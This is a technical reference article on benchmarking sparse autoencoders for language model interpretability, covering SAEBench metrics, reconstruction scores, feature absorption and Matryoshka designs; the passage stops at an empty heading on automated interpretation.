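# Benchmarking sparse autoencoders for language model interpretability: which evaluations reflect real-world usefulness

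## What a sparse autoencoder is and what there is to evaluate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal signals to break them into parts a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. SAEs became popular in 2023, and researchers have since published thousands of them for open models. Judging an SAE's quality is hard because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Researchers instead score SAEs on indirect measures, and they disagree about how well higher scores indicate a more useful SAE.

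### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any layer, the state of the computation for one token is a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. Most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) concerns the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. Researchers have run most SAE evaluations on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token.

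One could try to interpret those numbers one at a time. This mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from an explanation known as the superposition hypothesis: a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and gives each concept a direction in the activation space instead of a neuron of its own. In symbols, an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers is a weighted sum of $m$ feature directions $f_j$, where $m$ is much larger than $n$ and almost all the weights $a_j$ are zero:

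$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, so if there are more than $n$ features, some must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others. The zeros matter because the model can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once. This account is still a hypothesis, and Lieberum and colleagues claim only that a significant fraction of activations seems to have this form.

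### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to recover the sum from the activation alone. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, with one entry for each latent. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are weights and biases that the SAE learns, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In the original design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$ that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Lieberum and colleagues reserve "latent" for these learned units and "feature" for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which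 made it easy to assume that an SAE's latents matched the model's concepts.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that controls how strongly the loss penalizes using them. Training is unsupervised because the SAE receives activations without any labels for what they mean.

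In a toy example with two dimensions and three latents, the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no decoder bias. The encoder weights are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4), each with a bias of −20. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 15 − 20 = −5, 20 − 20 = 0 and 25 − 20 = 5. The ReLU turns this into $z$ = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction from a single latent. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5. The code (3, 4, 0) would also reproduce the activation exactly, but with two active latents and a loss of 0.7, so training favours the single latent.

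Suppose the language model had in fact built (3, 4) from two separate features, "French" along the first axis and "legal text" along the second, and that (0.6, 0.8) was not a feature direction in the model. The SAE's single-feature answer would then be wrong but have a lower loss than the correct two-feature answer. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists this merging of independent concepts among the known problems of sparsity as a training goal.

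The toy SAE has a second fault. For the weaker activation (2.7, 3.6) its third latent takes the value 2.5 where 4.5 would be right, because the bias that keeps the other latents silent also shrinks the one that fires. Several later designs separate the question of which latents fire from the question of how strongly. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven kinds of SAE:

- ReLU, the original, sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to keep the active latents few.
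- TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the quota to a whole batch of tokens, so that one token may use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.
- Gated has one path in the encoder that decides which latents fire and another that sets their strength.
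- P-Annealing changes the penalty in the course of training, from a sum of the latents' values towards a count of the active ones.
- Matryoshka requires nested subsets of the latents each to reconstruct the activation alone, which favours keeping general concepts whole.

A TopK version of the toy SAE, with K = 1 and encoder weights equal to the decoder directions, would compute 2.7, 3.6 and 4.5 for the weaker activation. It would keep only the 4.5 and reconstruct the activation exactly.

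Width and L0 describe the size of any SAE. Width is the number of latents. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents has about 28 for every dimension of the residual stream. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and researchers usually aim for a value between 20 and 200.

Many researchers work with SAEs that others have trained, since training a full set takes a lot of computation. Gemma Scope, the collection that Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2024, contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different L0. It covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, with widths from 16,000 to about a million. The team used more than a fifth as much computation as went into training GPT-3. Google DeepMind released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in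 December 2025. Its technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reproducing an activation. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team trained the new SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka loss and has given lower priority to basic research on tools like SAEs.

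### Probes, ablation and baselines

Most evaluations of SAEs combine a few older techniques. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled concept. Given a thousand texts in French and a thousand in other languages, logistic regression finds a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the activation $x$ comes from a French text and negative otherwise. Researchers use probes in two distinct ways. They train a probe on an SAE's latents and use its accuracy to measure how much the latents reveal about French. They also train a probe on the raw activations as a baseline to compare the SAE against, since this probe can detect French without an SAE.

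Ablation tests what a latent does. The researcher encodes an activation, sets the latent to zero, decodes, and lets the language model continue from the altered vector. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the next token that lost the most probability was "s", as one would expect in English. Real SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, and the error $x - \hat{x}$ could itself disturb the model. For some of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues therefore compute this error before the edit and add it back afterward. The rest of the model then receives $x - z_j d_j$, the original activation minus the contribution of latent $j$.

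A baseline is a simpler method that does the same job. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with the model's neurons, random directions, and the components found by two classical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. SAEBench also reports PCA, which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation in the activations as possible. PCA reconstructs every activation perfectly when all its components are used, but nearly all of them are active on every token, so its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions in the residual stream. These baselines are other ways of splitting an activation into parts. A plain probe or an instruction in the prompt is a more demanding comparison because it addresses the task directly.

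### Why every score is a proxy

Researchers do not know the features $f_j$ of a real language model, so they cannot compare them with the decoder directions $d_j$ and count the matches. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote in *SAEBench*, the web post that announced their test suite, that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable metric, and McDougall and colleagues repeated the sentence almost word for word a year later.

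All current scores are therefore proxy metrics. They measure something that should accompany finding the right features, such as a small reconstruction error or a latent that a person can describe. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench, explains why errors in the proxies add up. SAE design progresses through small comparisons. Someone changes the penalty or the activation function and reports a better score, and others build on the winner. These gains accumulate only if the score ranks SAEs correctly. Otherwise, researchers put their effort into changes that only look better and miss real improvements.

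### SAEBench

Until 2025, most papers on new SAE designs reported little beyond how well the SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to evaluate SAEs more broadly, with eight evaluations that they sorted into four groups.

| Evaluation | Group | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstruction | How much of the model's prediction performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
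| Automated interpretability | Interpretability | How well a language model can predict, from a written description of a latent, which texts make it fire |
| Sparse probing | Concept detection | Accuracy of a probe that sees only the k latents most associated with a concept |
| Feature absorption | Concept detection | How much of a general concept has moved from its own latent into more specific ones |
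| RAVEL | Disentanglement | Whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and leaves its other attributes alone |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Disentanglement | How far ablating a few latents frees a biased probe from an unwanted signal, such as gender |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Disentanglement | Whether ablating the latents for one class harms the probe for that class and spares the others |
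| Unlearning | Disentanglement | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and keeps other knowledge |

The team trained more than 200 SAEs of the seven kinds listed earlier, at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each combination, they aimed for six levels of L0, from 20 to 640. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream of two models, Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and the much smaller Pythia-160M at layer 8. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, so differences in score should come from the design and not the data. Some designs ranked differently on different evaluations, which is the main reason to use more than one evaluation.

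Most of the suite's evaluations need labelled concepts, which are scarce. Sparse probing, for instance, uses 35 yes-or-no tasks drawn from five datasets, on subjects such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks leave a great many latents untested in an SAE with 65,000 of them. A later addition to the suite, sae-probes, raises the number of probing datasets from five to 113.

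Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight results into one score. They argue that users want different things from an SAE and that the scores differ in scale and noise, so any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs. The argument is sound, but readers still get no advice on which of the eight scores to trust.

### Four uses and four conditions

The choice of evaluation depends first on what the SAE is for. One use is describing a model's concepts in words, based on the SAE's latents, and automated interpretability is the evaluation closest to this. Another is detecting a concept that the researcher can already name, for example to flag harmful requests, and the relevant tests are sparse probing and absorption. A third is changing a model's behaviour, by editing a fact or removing a bias, and the relevant tests are RAVEL, SCR, TPP and unlearning. The remaining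 use is discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected cue that biases a model's outputs.

Discovery differs from detection and editing in that the concept is an output rather than an input. *Position* (2025) draws this distinction in defending SAEs as tools for finding unknown concepts. It argues that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks with known concepts and need not discourage their use for discovery. None of the eight evaluations in SAEBench scores discovery directly, so if this argument is right, the standard suite omits the task to which SAEs are best suited.

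The conditions below are this reference's own way of organizing the evidence on whether to trust a score for any of the four uses.

1. The same SAE gets the same score again. Many evaluations involve chance, for instance in the choice of latents to describe or of texts to train a probe on. If two runs on one SAE differ by 0.05, a gap of 0.03 between two SAEs says nothing.

2. A better SAE scores higher. To check this, researchers need a case where they know which SAE is better by some other route. They can invent the features themselves and generate artificial activations from them, or they can follow one SAE through its training, since it ought to score higher at the end than near the start.

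3. A trained SAE beats a control SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which the decoder directions or the encoder weights stayed frozen at random values. Those parts are where an SAE stores what it has learned about the model's concepts. A score that reflects such learning should therefore drop sharply when they are random.

4. The SAE beats cheaper methods or does what they cannot. Lieberum and colleagues note that SAEs can be highly expensive and difficult to train, unlike probes and steering vectors (directions that one adds to an activation to shift the output). An SAE that only matches a probe has not earned its cost. It may still earn it where a probe is no help, because a probe needs labels and nobody can label a concept that they have not yet thought of.

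Chanin's audit judges metrics by five properties, which add detail to the conditions on repeatability and ranking. A good metric should have low noise, agree with known features, and rise during training. The differences it finds between SAEs should be clearly larger than its noise, and its ranking of them should stay the same when someone changes a setting that ought not to matter, such as how many latents to ablate. Chanin adds that low noise and clear differences are weak evidence of a good metric by themselves, since an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would have both.

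Comparing an SAE with simpler methods tests the SAE more than it tests the evaluation. If random controls do as well as trained SAEs on an evaluation, a good score on it isn't evidence that an SAE has learned anything. But an evaluation may still be sound when every SAE does worse on it than a plain probe, and the result then reflects a weakness in the SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks, but they kept those tasks in the suite.

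## Reconstruction and sparsity, and how they mislead

The two simplest scores for an SAE measure how closely it reproduces activations and how few latents it uses to do so. Both come from its training loss, and researchers can compute them on any language model without labelled data. But an SAE can score well on both even when its latents don't match the model's concepts, and sometimes it scores well because of that mismatch.

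### Measuring reconstruction

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction over a sample of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2$$

Its size depends on how large the activations are, which varies between models and layers, so an MSE of 40 means little alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide it by the error of a trivial method that returns the mean activation $\bar{x}$ for every token. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the explained variance:

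$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

If the trivial method has an error of 200, an MSE of 40 means an explained variance of 0.8. Perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Both measures count errors of the same size equally, but an error can affect the language model's output only if later layers use the part of the activation it changes. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same MSE, TopK SAEs disturbed GPT-2's predictions less than other designs did. Researchers therefore also run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and check how well the model still predicts text.

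The usual measure of prediction is the cross-entropy loss. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Loss recovered combines three such losses:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unaltered model, $H^*$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means that it raises the loss as much as zeroing the activations does.

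Suppose the original loss is 2.5, the loss with zeros is 12.5 and the loss with the SAE is 2.8. The score is (2.8 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.97. The SAE has cut the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean, $e^{-\text{loss}}$) by about a quarter, from 8.2 percent to 6.1 percent, even though the score suggests that almost nothing was lost.

The score hides this because its zero point is so low. A model would get a loss of 12.5 by guessing at random among some 270,000 tokens. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the model has computed up to that layer, and nearly any reconstruction does far better. An SAE with a loss of 3.5 would cut the typical probability by 63 percent and still score 0.90. The zero point also varies, so comparing the score across layers or models is risky. If zeros at another layer led to a loss of 7.5, the SAE with a loss of 2.8 would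 score 0.94 there for the same damage.

Gao and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and proposed measuring how much computation it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE in place. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and reconstructed activations about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. It scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place was what would be expected from a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation.

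The two figures describe the same rise in loss. The 10 percent figure looks drastic partly because a language model's loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in computation. It is still more informative, because researchers have some idea of how a model trained with a tenth of the computation differs from the original. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the problem with the ratio applies to any model.

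Karvonen and colleagues also provide a score based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change across all possible next tokens. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability assigned to the token that came next, so better predictions on some tokens can cancel out worse ones on others. Any change from the model's original predictions increases the divergence, even if it makes them more accurate. However, the normalized version of the score also uses zeroed activations as its reference point, so it can look too good for the same reason as loss recovered.

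### The sparsity-fidelity frontier

A reconstruction score means little without the L0, because an SAE reconstructs better when more of its latents can fire. Researchers therefore train each design at several L0 values and plot reconstruction against L0. The curve through the best results is called the sparsity-fidelity frontier. One design is better than another on this measure if it reconstructs better at the same L0. Gao and colleagues used such a plot to show that TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents did better than ReLU SAEs of the same width and about as well as Gated SAEs.

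The SAEs being compared must also have the same width. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing MSE across widths is unfair, since an SAE with more latents to choose from can reconstruct better simply because its choice carries more information.

The reconstruction-sparsity frontier became the default metric partly because it is convenient. Karvonen and colleagues computed the reconstruction and sparsity scores in about nine minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, with no setup. RAVEL took 45 minutes per SAE, after 45 minutes of setup. The frontier also measures what SAEs are trained to do, so improvements in training tend to show up clearly.

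There was also a theoretical reason. If activations really are sums of a few feature directions, the true features should reconstruct them with few active latents. Researchers hoped that the converse would hold, and that an SAE with accurate and sparse reconstructions would have found the true features. Training for this goal does produce many interpretable latents, which gives the hope some support. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly tied to the language model's behaviour. The sparsity term is based on a guess about what good latents look like.

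An SAE could score well on reconstruction and sparsity yet explain nothing, as a thought experiment in both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues shows. In it, an SAE has infinitely many latents, one for every possible direction of the activation, and exactly one fires on each token. This SAE would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, so no real SAE could beat it on the frontier. But it would be a lookup table. A French contract and a French will would activate two unrelated latents, and no latent would stand for "French" or "legal text".

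In two dimensions, a TopK SAE with K = 1 can reconstruct activations almost perfectly using 360 latents whose decoder directions are spaced one degree apart. Every activation lies within half a degree of one of these directions, so the squared error is at most 0.01 percent of the activation's squared length. The number of latents needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so real SAEs are far from this limit when they reconstruct a residual stream of 2,304 numbers.

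They may approach it on parts of the activation. Some features might vary along a curve instead of a single direction. For example, a representation of the time of day could run around a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle. These SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a smaller arc. In a real SAE, latents used this way would be unavailable for rarer features, even as the loss improved.

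A finite SAE can also score better on the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity by learning ordinary features incorrectly. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data on which the SAE with the true features reconstructs worse than one whose latents mix features together.

### How feature absorption arises

Feature absorption is the best-studied way that pressure for sparsity makes an SAE's latents worse. It occurs when one concept implies another. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, every pig is a mammal, so a latent for "pig" and a latent for "mammal" should both fire on a text about a pig. The SAE can use one fewer latent if the "pig" latent also represents "mammal" and the "mammal" latent stays off.

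Suppose the language model represents "mammal" as the direction (1, 0) and "pig" as (0, 1). A text about a cow then has the activation (1, 0), and a text about a pig has (1, 1). Two SAEs with two latents each could represent these activations as follows:

| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Latent values for the cow text | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
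| Latent values for the pig text | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents for the pig text | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of latent values for the pig text | 2 | 1.41 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder with weights (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) and no biases can produce the values in the right-hand column. The first latent now detects mammals that are not pigs, and the second latent's decoder direction combines "pig" with "mammal". Both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower training loss and a lower L0, so it would rank as the better SAE on a frontier plot.

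The damage is easy to overlook. If 5 of 100 texts about mammals are about pigs, the first latent fires on the other 95. A person who reads those 95 texts will label the latent "mammal" and have no reason to suspect that it misses pigs.

TopK SAEs don't penalize the latents' values, but the incentive remains. If one latent can represent both concepts, another of the k active latents can be used to reduce the error elsewhere.

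Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and first produced it in a small artificial setting. They generated 50-dimensional activations from four orthogonal features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 could fire only if feature 0 did, with nothing else changed, the latent for feature 0 fired only in the absence of feature 1, and the decoder direction for feature 1 also contained feature 0. The other two features were unaffected. *A is for Absorption* also proves that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this setting.

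### The first-letter task

Looking for absorption in a real model requires a general concept, many specific concepts that imply it, and reliable labels. Spelling provides all three. The word "short" implies "starts with S" just as "pig" implies "mammal", and anyone can check the label. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word to complete in the same way. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the new word. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent that best matched each probe.

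No SAE matched the probes at detecting first letters. Sparser SAEs tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words starting with their letter. Letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 caught most of these words but also fired on words starting with other letters.

In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a good detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

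Latent 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on the words that activated it, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

Chanin and colleagues ablated the active latents to test whether Gemma-2-2B used this contribution for spelling. Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other. When they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The model therefore relied on the part of the latent that pointed along "starts with S". These ablations are stronger evidence than a correlation between a latent and a probe.

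Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a general latent breaks into several recognizable parts. Another SAE had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Such splitting does little harm, since a researcher can find both latents and use them together. After absorption, the missing cases are scattered among latents for particular words, and a researcher can't tell from the general latent which cases are missing. Someone monitoring a model through a latent for deceptive behaviour could therefore miss certain kinds of deception.

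### Scoring absorption

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption by counting clear cases. For each letter, they identified the main latents, allowing more than one if the feature had split. They then collected the words on which the probe was right but none of the main latents fired. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly classified as starting with that letter.

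They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their metric probably underestimates absorption, because it omits cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later token, and ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

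Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$, also of length 1. If the latent has the value $a_i$, it contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ along the probe's direction. The score for one word compares the contributions of the main latents, $S_{\text{main}}$, with those of the absorbing latents, $S_{\text{abs}}$:

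$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

The formula applies only if the probe classifies the word correctly and the main latents contribute less than the activation's full amount, $x \cdot p$. If they contribute that amount or more, the word scores 0. The final score is the average over all correctly classified words, and the published charts show 1 minus this average so that higher is better.

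For example, suppose the activation for "short" contains 10 units along the "starts with S" direction. The main latent fires weakly, with a value of 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, so it contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 units. Two other latents contribute 40 × 0.12 = 4.8 units and 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 units. The absorption score for this word is 6 / (6 + 3) = 0.67. Suppose also that the probe correctly classifies 100 test words starting with S. If 90 of them score 0, six score 0.67, and four score 1 because their main latent is completely inactive, the average is 0.08. The older count could have included at most those last four words.

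The newer score detects more cases of absorption but is also less strict about what counts as one. Its formula has optional thresholds for how closely an absorbing latent must align with the probe and how much it must contribute, but SAEBench turns both off by default. Any latent outside the main set that contributes a positive amount along the probe's direction then counts as absorbing, even if the overlap is accidental. The score also uses no ablation, so it cannot show that the language model uses the contribution.

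First-letter spelling is a narrow test of absorption, and an SAE might handle spelling differently from topics or intentions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption score to families of related concepts and reports it beside explained variance and cross-entropy scores. Chanin left the absorption score out of the 2026 audit of SAEBench because it measures one fault rather than general quality, so the audit offers no evidence on how repeatable the score is.

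### Matryoshka SAEs and the limits of the frontier

If the frontier were a good guide to quality, designs that did well on it would also do well on the other evaluations. Karvonen and colleagues could check this with their suite of SAEs. The results below are all for Gemma-2-2B, and the SAEs have 65,000 latents except where widths are compared.

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of these differences shrank, though P-Annealing and ReLU still reconstructed worse than the rest. Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth of seven in the range where reconstruction differed most between designs. Yet at an L0 between 40 and 200, they scored best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They led the other designs by 30 to 40 percent on absorption and SCR.

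The pig example shows why a Matryoshka SAE has less absorption. Suppose the "mammal" latent belongs to a small subset that must reconstruct activations without the "pig" latent. If "mammal" fires on the pig text, the subset returns (1, 0) for (1, 1), a squared error of 1. If it does not fire, the subset returns (0, 0) and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every pig text, but reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.06 when the penalty constant is 0.1. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in a small artificial model with general and specific features, the general latent in a standard SAE stopped firing whenever a specific one fired, and the Matryoshka SAE avoided this.

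The same mechanism explains the weaker reconstruction. The full Matryoshka SAE is somewhat less accurate so that its subsets can reconstruct activations on their own. The reconstruction-sparsity frontier measures this loss of accuracy but not the benefit.

The five wins have limits. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs. Their advantage on SCR did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model being weaker on the tested concepts. Their success on absorption is the least surprising result, because they were designed to reduce it. Chanin later found SCR and TPP to be unreliable. But Matryoshka SAEs are not the only evidence against judging SAEs by the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. P-Annealing consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption, although Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss.

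### Effects of width and L0

Width and L0 affect the scores in conflicting ways. Karvonen and colleagues compared the three widths in their suite and also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. The main trends were:

| Score | With more latents | With a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Better |
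| SCR | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka | Sometimes best at moderate values |
| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Sometimes best at moderate values |

Anyone who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would pick the widest one available. Its latents would probably be easy to describe, but it would also have more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider SAEs split general concepts into too many specific latents. SCR ablates a fixed number of latents, so it would then remove only part of a concept, and the score would fall. They repeated the test with between 5 and 500 ablated latents, and most designs still got worse with width. ReLU SAEs were an exception, but they had the lowest scores.

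Training might account for part of the trend. All the SAEs in the main comparison were trained on the same amount of text, so the wider ones had less data for each latent. In earlier work, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents were generally better on all their measures, including how well a single latent detects a known concept. They did not measure absorption, so their results do not contradict the later ones.

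Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 suits every task and recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. SAEs scored best on RAVEL and TPP at L0 values above 400, well outside the usual range. This may be because a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to change separately.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and is not a matter of preference. If L0 is lower than the number of features in a typical activation, the SAE has to merge features that tend to occur together. If L0 is too high, the SAE also mixes features, though in their experiments more of its latents remained correct than when L0 was too low. They propose finding the right value from the decoder directions, which should overlap least when each latent represents one feature. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best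 sparse probing results. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

The two positions are partly compatible. There may be one L0 at which an SAE best matches the model's features, and a researcher may still prefer a lower L0 to have fewer latents to read. But if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, the low-L0 end of the frontier is a poor place to compare designs, because good reconstruction there can result from merged features. Karvonen and colleagues saw the largest differences between designs at those low L0 values.

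### Reconstruction as a minimum requirement

Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. It is worth keeping because an SAE's latents describe only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs. If the language model's predictions get much worse when the reconstruction replaces the activation, the error contains something the model relies on that no latent represents. An explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of latents could then leave out a step that the behaviour depends on.

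Poor reconstruction can also be a sign that training has gone wrong. In wide SAEs, many latents may stop firing. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents became inactive, which made the MSE substantially worse. With countermeasures, only 7 percent were inactive in their SAE with 16 million latents.

Reconstruction scores are also unusually precise. Chanin followed several SAEs through training and found that no other score separated them as clearly and steadily as MSE. In a second test with four closely related Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 scores reliably told them apart, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. MSE is therefore useful for detecting that a change to the training method has had some effect, but the effect may not be an improvement, as the pig example shows.

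How accurately an SAE must reconstruct activations depends on its use. An SAE that reconstructs poorly can still detect a single concept if it has a reliable latent for that concept, but accounting for everything a layer passes on requires a small error. No source sets a general threshold, and loss recovered would be a bad basis for one because its zero point varies between models and layers. The rise in loss, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, is easier to interpret, and comparing it between SAEs of the same width and L0 on the same layer avoids most of the problems with loss recovered.

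## Interpretability of single latents

An SAE can reconstruct activations closely with latents that nobody understands, so researchers also examine latents one at a time. They call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp what it responds to. Someone who describes a latent as "dog breeds" may be making any of three claims:

- The description fits the passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
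- The description predicts all of the latent's firing. The latent is active wherever a text mentions a dog breed and silent everywhere else.
- The language model uses the latent to represent dog breeds, so changing the latent's value changes what the model writes about them.

A latent can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Its twenty strongest examples might all name dog breeds while it fires more weakly on cats and cars. Or it might fire on the right passages even though the direction it adds has no effect on later layers. Most published scores test how well a description predicts when a latent fires, and few test whether the model uses the latent.

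### Automated interpretation

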